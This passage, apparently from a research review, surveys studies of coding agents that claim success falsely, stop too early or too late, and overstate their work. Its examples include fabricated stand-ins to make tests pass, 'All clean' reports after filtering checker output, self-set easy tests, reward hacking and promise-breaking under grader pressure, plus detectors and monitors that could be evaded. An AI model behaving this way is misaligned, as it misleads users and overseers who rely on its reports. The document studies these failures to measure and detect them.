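The agent's instructions also mattered. When Matter added the safeguards from the last row to Repo2Run, another setup agent, all 16 runs still ended with passing tests. Changing how the agent issued commands reduced this to 13. The number fell to zero only after a new prompt put less emphasis on passing tests and the program stopped repeating that goal after every step. The model was the same throughout, so its training cannot explain the drop from 16 to zero. Training may still explain why the model fabricated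 in nearly every run without safeguards.

These samples are small and come from a few artificial projects. In another comparison, Matter used a gentler request, asking agents to report whether the tests passed rather than to make them pass. All 24 runs on the impossible projects still produced a stand-in.

### Completion claims checked against the record

In *Building to the Test*, several closing messages combined a true test result with a doubtful description of the product. One GPT-5.5 run reported 222 passed tests and reusable table components, but it delivered only a single 1,758-line file and no library. Another run listed services for selection, sorting and sizing. The list was literally true because the services existed, but the demonstration never called them, and the 222 passes were no evidence that they worked.

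*AgentSWE* checked such claims systematically for two of its three kinds of task: building an agent from nothing and improving an existing one. The researchers compared each final report with the builder's commands, the delivered files and the feedback the builder had received. They counted a claim as unsupported only if these records contradicted it. Failure on the new cases did not by itself make a claim unsupported, because the builder had never seen those cases.

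| What the final report said | Reports | Contradicted by the record |
|---|---|---|
| Work complete | 40 | 9 |
| Work partly complete or failed | 21 | 0 |

If errors were equally likely in both kinds of report, all nine errors would fall among the completion claims only about 1.6% of the time. Part of the imbalance may arise because a builder that admits failure usually makes fewer claims that a record could contradict.

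In four of the six unsupported reports on newly built agents, the builder said its code worked without having run the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required files for both example cases, but the delivered version differed from every version it had run. A check after the last edit would have exposed the problem or made the claim true. In another case, GPT-5.5 described improvements from a later version, but the benchmark had selected an earlier one for delivery. GPT-5.5 may have been mistaken about which version counted.

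Nine in 40 is a low estimate if the standard is whether the user got what they asked for. When building agents from scratch, the builders claimed completion in 23 reports, but only three of all 50 deliveries scored above 50 on the new cases, so at least 20 of those claims described an agent that scored 50 or less. Many of these builders may have been sincere, since they had seen only two examples and had often done well on them.

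The agents the builders delivered also made false claims. In the third kind of task, which added features to existing products, 13 of 33 deliveries reported at least one outcome that their own logs or data contradicted. One reported applying a change to a user's files exactly once when it had never applied it. A builder can therefore put a premature victory declaration into a product, where it will recur each time the product runs.

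*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, by Advani, measures how often failed runs end in a claim of success. It uses 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, in which agents handle simulated customer service requests and a program compares the final database with the correct one. Of these, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the closing messages by typical phrases, such as "successfully" for a claim of success and "I cannot" for an admission of failure. People who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

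| Type of service | Failed runs | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

"Admitted failure" is a generous label, because it includes messages that handed the customer to a human or asked whether to proceed.

The second set of runs comes from AppWorld, in which agents write code to operate everyday apps for email, payments and shopping. The agents can record their own verdict, success or failure, in a database, so nobody has to infer it from their wording. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded verdict, the agent recorded success.

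That figure leaves out agents that stopped without recording a verdict, so the share of all failed runs would be lower. It covers only two of the four agent designs that Advani examined. In the other two, the surrounding program always recorded "success" when the agent finished, so that record is not evidence of the model's judgement. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also much older than those in the other benchmarks here.

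People who read only the agent's account would have trouble spotting these failures, and language models also have trouble. In tau2-bench, no language-model judge scored above 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones, even when given the full task specification. Guessing would score 0.5. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training, so the runs contained signs of failure that the judges missed.

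In tau2-bench, the share of failed runs that ended in false success ranged from 13% to 79% across models. The highest rate was for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Training rewards may not explain these differences, because the models also differ in size, training text and example conversations.

Zhao and colleagues cite Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which found that reinforcement learning after the initial training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. These exploits are shortcuts in the work and don't include false reports about it.

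Advani suggests that the rate of false success is low in telecom because the simulated customer also has access to the system and can notice that the problem remains. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can inspect or change the records. Since only telecom has this independent check, other differences between the tasks could also explain its low rate.

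## Measurements of stopping too early and too late

A benchmark score shows whether the final patch works, but not whether the agent stopped at the right time. To measure that, researchers save the patch after every step and test all the saved versions after the run. On short bug fixes, these tests show that agents tend to stop late. In a typical solved run, a third to more than half of the steps come after the patch is correct. On tasks that would take an expert weeks, agents often hand in incomplete or wrong work, and often run out of time.

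### Work after the first correct patch

*Termination Lag* defines F as the first step at which the patch passes the hidden tests, and S as the step at which the agent stops. The lag is S − F, and dividing it by S gives the share of the run that came after the solution. Suppose an agent makes the correct edit at step 10, then takes 40 more steps to rerun tests, read related code and review its changes. Its lag is 40 steps, or 80% of the 50-step run. An agent that submits the same edit right away has almost no lag but gets the same benchmark score.

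The table gives medians for solved runs on two sets of bug-fixing tasks. SWE-bench Verified uses Python projects, and SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine programming languages.

| Model and benchmark | First correct patch (step) | Lag (steps) | Share of run after first correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 34 | 18 | 37% |
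| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 38 | 57 | 60% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 50 | 56 | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Verified | 9 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 9 | 6 | 36% |

(Each median is calculated separately, so the columns do not add up exactly, and GPT-6 Luna's first figure includes the few runs that later broke a correct patch.)

Agents spent 48% to 63% of the extra steps on verification and another 15% to 29% on reading files and reviewing changes. In most settings they rarely edited the program further, but some of these edits broke it, and 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch ended with a broken one. Laguna-XS.2 broke correct patches most often on the Multilingual tasks, at 39%, but it repaired most of them before it stopped.

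The lag measure counts all work after the hidden tests pass as unnecessary, which is too strict for a user who wants more than those tests check. In the postcode example, the patch would pass the hidden tests while the build was still broken. If the agent then spent 15 steps running the build and repairing the label code, the measure would count all 15 as lag.

Late stopping can also be reasonable caution, since the agent cannot see the scoring tests. Qwen3-Coder solved 43.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. When it reached a correct patch, its first edit to the program was already correct 82% of the time, so it would have solved only about 36% of the tasks if it had always submitted its first edit. For Laguna-XS.2 on the Multilingual tasks, the same calculation gives about 25%, compared with the 48% it actually solved.

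### Stopping when the tests pass

An agent can see whether the tests it runs have passed, so a practical rule could stop the run when they pass. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 6,000 recorded runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified tasks. The researchers replayed each run, scored the intermediate patches with the hidden tests, and worked out what would have happened if a rule had ended the run earlier. This comparison is more precise than running the agent again, because the two versions of a run are identical up to the stop.

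They call the signal a "self-test", but it mostly means running the project's existing tests, not tests the agent wrote. A self-test counts only if the agent has already changed the program. They compared three rules:

- **First pass:** submit as soon as a self-test passes.
- **Second pass:** submit when a self-test passes twice in a row on the same patch.
- **Last pass:** let the run finish, but if the agent changed the patch after its last passing self-test, submit the version that passed.

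The last-pass rule saves no work because it only chooses which patch to submit. The table shows results for Qwen3.6-27B in two agent frameworks, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. Savings are reductions in the cost of the tokens the model reads and writes.

| Rule | mini-SWE-agent: cost saved | mini-SWE-agent: change in tasks solved | SWE-agent: cost saved | SWE-agent: change in tasks solved |
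|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 24–31% | Down by up to 3.9 points | 60% | −5.4 points |
| Second pass | 18–23% | −1.0 to −1.7 points on new runs | 54% | −2.8 points |
| Last pass | None | Up by at most 0.4 points | None | +0.3 points |

Before testing the second-pass rule, Yang and colleagues decided to accept it only if they could rule out a loss of more than two points. In a repeat with 386 new runs, the loss was one point, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a loss of more than two.

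The second-pass rule loses more solved tasks in SWE-agent than in mini-SWE-agent because SWE-agent does more useful work after its tests pass. The rule would have stopped 88% of SWE-agent runs. In 40% of those, the agent went on to change its patch, and for every 100 changed patches, it repaired eight more than it broke. Together, these rates give the 2.8-point loss in the table (0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08 = 0.028). In mini-SWE-agent, the agent changed its patch in only 10% of the runs the rule would have stopped.

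For another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, changes made after the first pass broke more patches than they repaired. Stopping at the first pass saved 19% of the cost and raised the share of solved tasks by 1.7 points. For three other models, the rules had almost no effect because the agents saw the project's tests pass in at most 6% of their runs. Some of those agents checked their work with their own scripts instead. When the researchers counted a successful script as a pass, stopping at the first one lowered Qwen3.6-27B's share of solved tasks by 8.7 points.

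Passing tests are a more reliable reason to stop than to claim success. The hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where a self-test had passed, so a report that the bug was fixed would have been wrong that often. Even when the agent had run the file or module that held the hidden tests, 28% of its patches failed, because the hidden versions include checks the agent has not seen. In mini-SWE-agent, only 2% to 6% of the runs with a passing self-test later went from a faulty patch to a correct one. Most faulty patches would therefore have stayed faulty if the agent had continued, so stopping after a self-test passes loses few solved tasks.

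An agent's decision to submit is an even weaker sign that its work is correct. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted its work every time but solved only 44% of the tasks, a figure based on that model's share of the runs. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), which appears to be the original study, found that between GPT-5 and Gemini, the model that submitted more often solved fewer tasks. Agents also tended to repeat the same wrong fix, so getting the same answer from several runs would be weak evidence that it is right.

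### Whether agents know when to stop

Yang and colleagues also asked Qwen3.6-27B, when it first passed a self-test, whether it would submit now. It agreed in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. When it continued, its patch was already correct 61% to 72% of the time. Replacing the original instruction to test edge cases with one to submit once the relevant tests passed saved only 8.4% of the cost, so the original instruction was not the main reason the model continued.

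Training the model to imitate its own runs, cut off at the second pass, changed the habit more. On average over six repetitions, cost fell by 30% and the share of solved tasks fell by 1.2 points, with individual changes ranging from −3.1 to +1.2 points. The trained agents also submitted more often without any passing test. When the researchers instead cut the runs off at random earlier points, the model learned to give up and solved only 2.2% of the tasks. As with the hinted runs in π-Distill, a model can learn to submit without learning to finish the work first.

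An agent can also stop too late on a task it will never solve. With perfect hindsight, ending each Qwen3.6-27B run in mini-SWE-agent at the best moment would have saved 75% of the total cost. About half of that saving would have come from stopping solved runs once the patch was correct, and the rest from abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeeded.

Hopeless runs are hard to recognise while they are still in progress. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models as monitors that predict failure from an agent's three most recent steps, and tested them on runs by GPT-5.6 Luna. On SWE-bench Verified, the monitor kept 99% of the runs that would have succeeded but stopped only 5% of those that would have failed, and the cost per solved task fell by 4.5%. On a set of harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, that cost fell by 24%, but the monitor also stopped 28% of the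 runs that would have succeeded.

### Unfinished work on long tasks

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 much larger tasks, such as writing a C compiler or rebuilding the Kubernetes server-management system in another language. They estimate that each task would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. The agents had two to ten hours. Most tasks came with visible tests, but stricter hidden checks decided the score, and failing a single check usually failed the whole task. All 13 combinations of model and agent program solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

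The researchers used GPT-5.5 to classify 526 failed runs on ten of the tasks:

| Main cause of failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty implementation | 219 | 41.6% |
| Time ran out | 165 | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | 81 | 15.4% |
| Premature termination | 40 | 7.6% |
| Poor checking of its own work | 21 | 4.0% |

On these figures, running out of time was four times as common as premature termination. But the premature termination category is narrow because each run received only one label, even if several fit. An agent that stopped early and handed in faulty code would usually count as a faulty implementation. Faulty implementations, premature terminations and poor checking together make up 53% of the failures, which is closer to the share in which an agent handed in work that was not ready, although some of the faulty implementations may also have run out of time. A single model assigned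 the labels, and nobody measured whether another judge would agree.

In one run labelled premature, Claude Opus 4.7 was writing a C compiler in Rust and had 778 of 780 visible tests passing. Near the end of its time budget, it submitted the work as final with two known failures and scored zero. Desai and colleagues did not tell agents how much time they had, so the agent could not know how little remained. Under the stopping rule described earlier, it had almost nothing to lose by continuing. Fixing both failures might still not have been enough, because the hidden tests included programs that the visible ones did not.

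In another run, the same model was extending an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format that browsers can run. It wrote its own test program, saw 34,212 checks pass and none fail, and submitted confidently. The hidden tests included invalid programs that the interpreter should have rejected, but the agent's test program had silently accepted them. The agent stopped because its own tests showed no failures, not because it ignored a failure it knew about.

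Working longer did not reliably help on these long tasks either. When Desai and colleagues ranked the runs at each task by tokens used, the fifth that used the fewest passed 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the fifth that used the most. Some agents stopped too early, but others got stuck and stopped too late, including one that made the same tool call 877 times in a row.

### Why the two sets of results differ

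The findings differ partly because the papers examined different kinds of runs. *Termination Lag* measures lag in solved runs, where the agent did not stop too early. The categories in *SWE-Marathon* describe only failed runs, where a premature stop is possible but many agents never had a correct version to submit. The same agent on the same tasks could therefore appear to stop too late if judged by its solved runs and too early if judged by its failed ones.

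Task length and test coverage probably explain some of the rest. Suppose an agent always stops when the visible tests pass, and each requirement those tests don't cover has a 95% chance of working. If a bug fix has one such requirement, the work is complete 95% of the time when the agent stops, so further checks would rarely find a problem. If a large program has 50 and they are independent, the chance that all of them work is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the agent would stop too early about 92% of the time.

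On the longer tasks in *Multi-step SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of individual steps but completed only 18.5% of whole tasks, which required every step to be right. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examined 83 failed runs on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks that is unrelated to the agent of the same name. The median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the requested change, and 84% of the failed runs broke no existing behaviour covered by the tests. *SpecBench* found larger gaps between results on visible and hidden tests for longer programs.

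Studies have measured agents stopping too late on short tasks and submitting incomplete work on long ones, but nobody has directly tested whether task length and weak tests cause the difference. That explanation is an inference, and the studies also differ in models, time limits and scoring. A direct test would give one agent tasks of different lengths, vary how many requirements the visible tests cover, and score the patch after every step. If the explanation is right, then as the visible tests cover fewer requirements, the agent should stop with less delay and submit incomplete work more often.

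These measurements also provide little evidence about the effect of the training reward, because none of the stopping studies compares models trained with different rewards. In SWE-Master's training, a test-pass reward coincided with late stopping and longer runs. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, by contrast, reinforcement learning shortened the median run from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3, a set of terminal tasks. The shorter runs did not come from giving up on the work, and the trained model solved tasks that the original had failed. Some of the steps it dropped may still have been checks that a user would have wanted.

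## Records of real use

In real use, a developer reads the agent's message before deciding whether to merge the work, deploy it or look more closely. The studies of when agents stop score patches instead, and nobody in them has to rely on the message. Logs of real sessions show that more than a third of work reports contain a claim that the agent's own record contradicts or does not support. Many of these claims appear alongside a test, push or deployment that did succeed.

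### Logs from developers who opted in

Most of this evidence comes from SWE-chat, a collection of coding-agent sessions (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). Developers with public repositories can install a tool called Entire, which records their conversations with coding agents and the commands the agents run, and links each session to the code the developer finally kept. By September 2026, the collection held almost 18,000 sessions, about 69% of them from Claude Code. Developers need an accurate account of the code more when they wrote none of it, and in 41% of sessions the agent wrote at least 99% of the code the developer kept. This share more than doubled over eight months.

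Yang and colleagues, at Peking University and Microsoft, studied what false claims look like by collecting cases from these conversations in which a user objected to a report and the agent conceded. They separately estimated how common such claims are by checking reports from a random sample of sessions.

For the first part, the researchers started with 1,221 passages that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept a case only if the user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted the error or corrected it. This left 395 claims from 297 cases. An agent may give in to a user who is wrong, so the researchers compared each claim with the commands, outputs and files in the log. They could classify 339 claims from these records, but not the other 56.

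They call a claim unfaithful if the evidence contradicts it or does not fully support it. The label does not imply an intention to deceive, and an unsupported claim may still be true.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent raised a default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh to see everything, but the page still requested 100 |
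| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to a line that showed only that the check had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent player, though no test had isolated that component |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reported that a fix was already in a pull request, which had merged over an hour before the fix existed |

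(A few claims belong to two categories, so the counts add up to more than 339.)

Overstated success is the largest category partly because it covers three kinds of error. In 110 claims, the agent had left out a required part of the work. In 71, the software failed under a condition that the agent had promised to handle. In 56, the agent inferred a working result from an intermediate step. For example, one agent tested a rebuilt plugin using a stand-in for the real program it had to connect to. The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it.

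The way the researchers found cases also favours this category. A user who tries a broken feature notices at once, but may never recount a list or question a plausible explanation. The 69.3% is therefore a share of the false claims that users caught, and the share among all false claims could be quite different.

### Three reports and the evidence behind them

In the earlier case of the misdirected push, the agent reported "Done" after 225 tests had passed. The tests were evidence that the merged code worked, but they did not check where it had been pushed. The user noticed that the pull request still had conflicts. The agent tried another branch name, which changed nothing, and then pushed the merge to the contributor's copy of the repository. It confirmed that the pull request pointed to the new version and had no conflicts. If it had made this check before first reporting "Done", it would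 have found the mistake itself.

In a second case, an agent pushed a fix for a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The deployment system had returned a healthy result, but it was labeled with an older version of the code. The new build had not started, and the old process was still running and responding to health checks. A health check shows only that the running service responds, so confirming that the service includes the fix also requires comparing version numbers.

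In the third case, a user complained about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that sets up the tables, and wrote that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent found that the routine processed the setup commands in chunks and skipped any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk did, so the commands after the comments, which would have created the tables, never ran. The agent had made the edit, but nobody had checked its effect, which a restart or a list of the tables would have revealed.

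A better test-pass reward could help more in some of these cases than in others. The third repair would fail hidden tests that start the program with an empty database, so training with such tests could discourage it. The first two errors concern where the agent sent its work and which version was running. Neither would affect the reward, however thorough the tests, because the training set-ups described earlier score the code in an isolated copy of the repository.

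A successful build can mislead in the same way as a successful test. One agent had to replace a text field with a dropdown list for choosing a domain. After it changed the form and the build succeeded, it reported, "All changes are in place." But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used text fields. Another agent had to make sure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all had their indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But the code stopped early for any table that already had a certain kind of key, so it would not restore a missing index on that table.

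### How many reports contain such a claim

For the random sample, Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions and took one report from each where they could. After removing messages that did not report on work, they had 435 reports. One researcher compared the claims with the log and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

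The 37% figure counts all reports found to contain an unfaithful claim, whether the claim is a harmless counting error or an announcement that a failed deployment succeeded. It therefore doesn't measure how often agents declare success too early. The true share could also be higher, because the researchers left claims unresolved when the log did not contain enough evidence.

The detector scores discussed below imply that about 484 of 2,356 claims were unfaithful, or roughly one in five. The average report contained nearly six checkable claims. If false claims were spread evenly and independently, about 70% of reports would contain at least one. The actual share is about half that, so the false claims cluster in certain reports. One reason could be that a single mistaken belief, such as thinking a fix has reached production, leads to several false statements in the same message.

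A session can succeed even if the agent makes an unfaithful claim. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate the success of sessions from 0 to 100, and 87.5% scored at least 50. Human ratings of 100 sessions were similar. Users may have fixed the problem later in the session, or the false claim may have concerned a detail. But the logs under-represent the worst sessions, since a developer who abandons an agent's work may never save the session to the repository.

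### What it takes to put a claim right

In 286 of the cases where a user objected, Yang and colleagues followed the conversation until the problem was resolved or the user moved on.

| Work on the disputed claim | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 3 | 4.3 | 9 |
| Commands and other tool calls by the agent | 19 | 35.2 | 85.8 |
| Recorded agent time, in minutes | 5.57 | 12.71 | 32.31 |

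The mean time is more than twice the median because a minority of cases took much longer than the rest. Both figures cover only the agent's responses and the commands it ran. They leave out the time the user spent reading, testing and writing the next message, which may matter more to the user.

In another respect, the figures are too high, because they count the work of finishing the task as well as the trouble caused by the false claim. If the agent with the misdirected push had said that it had not checked the pull request, somebody would still have had to push the code to the right place. An honest report would have spared the user having to discover the problem, and perhaps a few exchanges.

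Users also expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. Excluding the first objection in each case, the figure was still 31%. Some of this frustration was probably with software that still did not work, and the comparison can't separate that from frustration with the agent's report.

### A detector that reads the log

The researchers used their categories to build FaithDetector, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It lists the checkable claims in a report, compares each with the log up to that point, and gives a verdict with supporting evidence. For comparison, they gave the same model the same report and log and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Neither method had access to the user's later objections.

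They scored both methods with the measure the Qwen team used for its judge agent, F1, which falls as false alarms or misses increase. They calculated it separately for the unfaithful and faithful claims. The plain average of the two scores, called macro-F1, gives the rarer unfaithful claims as much weight as the faithful ones. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

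| Measure | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 (86.98%) | 289 (59.71%) |
| False alarms, out of 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 for faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The difference is clearer in the number of missed claims, which was 63 for FaithDetector and 195 for the plain request. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, which loads more entries as the user scrolls. The code loaded them only when the user pressed a button, which FaithDetector flagged and the plain request did not. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file because the agent had not looked at the file afterwards, although that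 installation normally creates it.

The plain request may have done worse only because it did not require a verdict on every claim. The researchers counted a claim as accepted if the model did not flag it, so a model that named two problems and stopped would be counted as missing any others. They acknowledge that their comparison does not isolate the benefit of the categories. They also wrote the labels that count as correct, and these may contain some of the same errors as the detector's output. Still, the result is much more encouraging than Advani's, in which judges of customer service runs often failed to recognise false success. Training agents to satisfy such a detector is riskier than using it to help a reviewer, because the agents might learn to evade it.

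### A growing share of developers' complaints

The cases came from a larger analysis by Tang and colleagues, who combined 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 chat histories exported by another tool, SpecStory. A language model searched each session for episodes where the developer corrected the agent or objected. A second pass discarded almost half as unsupported, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and agreed that 93% were genuine.

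Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640. It was less common than breaking an explicit instruction (38%) or misreading what the developer wanted (27%), but more common than faulty code (18%). In more than a quarter of the inaccurate reports, the agent had also broken an instruction, for instance when it claimed to have met a condition set by the developer but had not.

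Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of problems per user message fell, while the share of problems that involved inaccurate self-reporting rose. That share can rise even if inaccurate reports become rarer. For example, if problems fell from 100 to 60 per thousand messages and the share rose from 20% to 25%, inaccurate reports would fall from 20 to 15 per thousand messages.

A change in the kinds of agent people used could also explain part of the trend. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 26.66% of episodes with agents that run in a terminal and 20.36% with agents built into a code editor, and terminal sessions became more common later in the period. If the terminal share grew from 10% to 60%, the overall figure would rise from 21.0% to 24.1% with no change in either kind of agent. Tang and colleagues found an upward trend within each group, but neither trend was statistically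 significant. The data therefore support the claim that reports cause a growing share of complaints, but not the claim that agents' reports are becoming less accurate.

### Incentive or misjudgement

The logs cannot show whether training rewards cause inaccurate reports, as Tang and colleagues suggest. An agent could also make most of these errors in good faith. The agent that repaired the database may have believed that the setup routine worked, and the agent that pushed to the wrong place had succeeded at everything it had checked.

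Researchers could use the random sample to find how many errors were of this kind by sorting its false claims by whether the agent had already seen the contrary evidence when it wrote the report. An agent that reports success after reading an error message is a different problem from one that never ran the check.

Comparing models from developers with different training methods would also help, but this is hardly possible with these logs. Tang and colleagues found that Claude models wrote 94.9% of the labelled responses in the SWE-chat sessions, and the SpecStory exports do not record which model was used.

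### The browser that did not compile

In January 2026, people publicly disputed whether Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, had announced a success while the build was broken. The company had set hundreds of agents to write a web browser from scratch. Wilson Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, on Cursor's website, that the agents had run for close to a week and written over a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

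Two days after Lin's post, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the published code did not compile and that the compiler stopped with 34 errors. Several recent automatic builds on GitHub had failed, and embedding-shapes went back through 100 commits (saved versions of the code) without finding one that compiled cleanly. The blogger conceded that Cursor's post never explicitly claimed that the browser worked, but argued that it gave that impression.

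The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, confirmed that the automatic builds had been failing and that the project had lacked build instructions. After Cursor added instructions, he followed them on 19 January and got a working browser window, which displayed Google's home page and his own site legibly but with obvious glitches. In a Hacker News thread posted by lumpa, a commenter named simonw, apparently Willison, wrote that the project could have been built all along and that only the builds on GitHub had failed. This contradicts the blogger's test of the 100 commits.

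Cursor replied that it had accepted some broken builds on purpose. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison (2026) quotes Lin as explaining that agents would have held one another up if every commit had to compile. Lin said that small errors disappeared within a few commits and did not accumulate. He added that Cursor had never meant the browser to be usable software. In a later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin wrote that a project run this way needs a final "green" branch, a version that agents regularly clean up before release.

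Lin also gave a peak rate of about 1,000 commits an hour. At that rate, 100 commits take six minutes, so the blogger's finding could fit Lin's account of short-lived errors. It would still have been reasonable to publish a version that compiled, because anyone who downloaded the code the blogger tested got a broken build.

People wrote the announcement, so the dispute is not evidence about agents' own completion reports. Lin's later post describes some of those reports. When he first asked a single Claude Opus 4.5 agent to build the browser, it "frequently stopped to proclaim success despite being far from it". After Cursor switched to OpenAI's models, a lead agent claimed completion too early. That agent had to plan the project, assign tasks, review and merge code, and decide when everything was finished. Lin blames the number of roles, and the final design gave planning and coding to separate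 agents. These are an engineer's recollections, without measurements, but they suggest that an agent's workload, as well as its training, can lead to premature claims.

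## What developers report about their own models

Developers know which reward they used and can watch a model change during training, so they can explain better than users why an agent stops early or overstates its work. Several describe models that guess how their work will be graded and act on that guess. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found that this tendency grew during one large training run. Newer models make far fewer false reports on developers' own tests.

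### An agent that sets itself an easy test

Yuqian Fu, who trained and evaluated large agents for coding and office tasks, gives the most direct account of early stopping in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*. In its reasoning, an agent would guess which tests the evaluation was likely to run. It then wrote a couple of easy tests, passed them and declared the task done without covering edge cases or meeting the real requirement. On office tasks, agents guessed what the user roughly expected and, after very few steps, handed over something that barely met it. In the postcode example, such an agent might guess that the grader will try an empty postcode, write that one test and stop.

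Fu calls this reward seeking, meaning that a model forms a picture of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. He first took it for reward hacking, then changed his mind. The agents did not rewrite the tests' expected results, write the answers into the code, exit before the tests could fail or tamper with the reward. A monitor that looks for such tricks would find nothing, because the agent does pass its own test, which checks very little. A model can also hack without reward seeking, for instance if it has learned a habit of skipping difficult tests.

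Thorough hidden tests should discourage this habit, but Fu's description does not make clear how thorough his were. In the Qwen team's data, runs with a patch written for the evaluator passed slightly less often than average. On short bug fixes, Qwen3.6-27B had the opposite habit of continuing to work after its tests passed, but Fu is mainly concerned with long tasks.

He reports that a crude loop that forces the agent to continue, or better example runs, improves the results a lot. If so, the agents could have done more than they delivered. He also writes that the problem tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable. He gives no figures for this, so it is one practitioner's impression, and he says the cause is still unclear.

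One of Fu's examples comes from an audit at Cursor. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an agent that could not reproduce a bug from 2019 because its environment already contained the repaired program. The agent inferred that somebody had fixed the bug and went looking for the fix. This small clue changed the whole run, but copying a known fix is closer to reward hacking than to the behaviour Fu describes.

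### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to help its user behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tell the two apart by giving a model false beliefs about the grader. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which, for example, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style it associates with the grader, the model is reward seeking.

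The researchers did not state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may suspect a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test and chose the users' style. The documents had to describe both parties' preferences because, in early trials that described only one party's, models inferred that the other wanted the same thing. A change in style could then have been an attempt to help the user. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

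To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, except with the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers attribute this partly to the original model, which already favoured the grader.

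They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3. This part of the training targeted only capabilities and came before any safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding style choices, six pairings of parties and two directions of preference. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader's style grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

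The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise. It was smaller and less certain on tasks that included an ethical dilemma and on ordinary programming exercises that the agent solved with tools. Those exercises are the closest to everyday coding work, so the evidence is weakest where it would be most relevant to users' complaints. Højmark and colleagues do not know the reason, but the models may have recalled the documents less often there.

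### Keeping a promise or finishing the task

In the promise task, an agent must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its word and completing the coding assignment. This time, one copy learned from invented documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

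| What the model believes the grader rewards | Early checkpoint breaks its promise | Late checkpoint breaks its promise |
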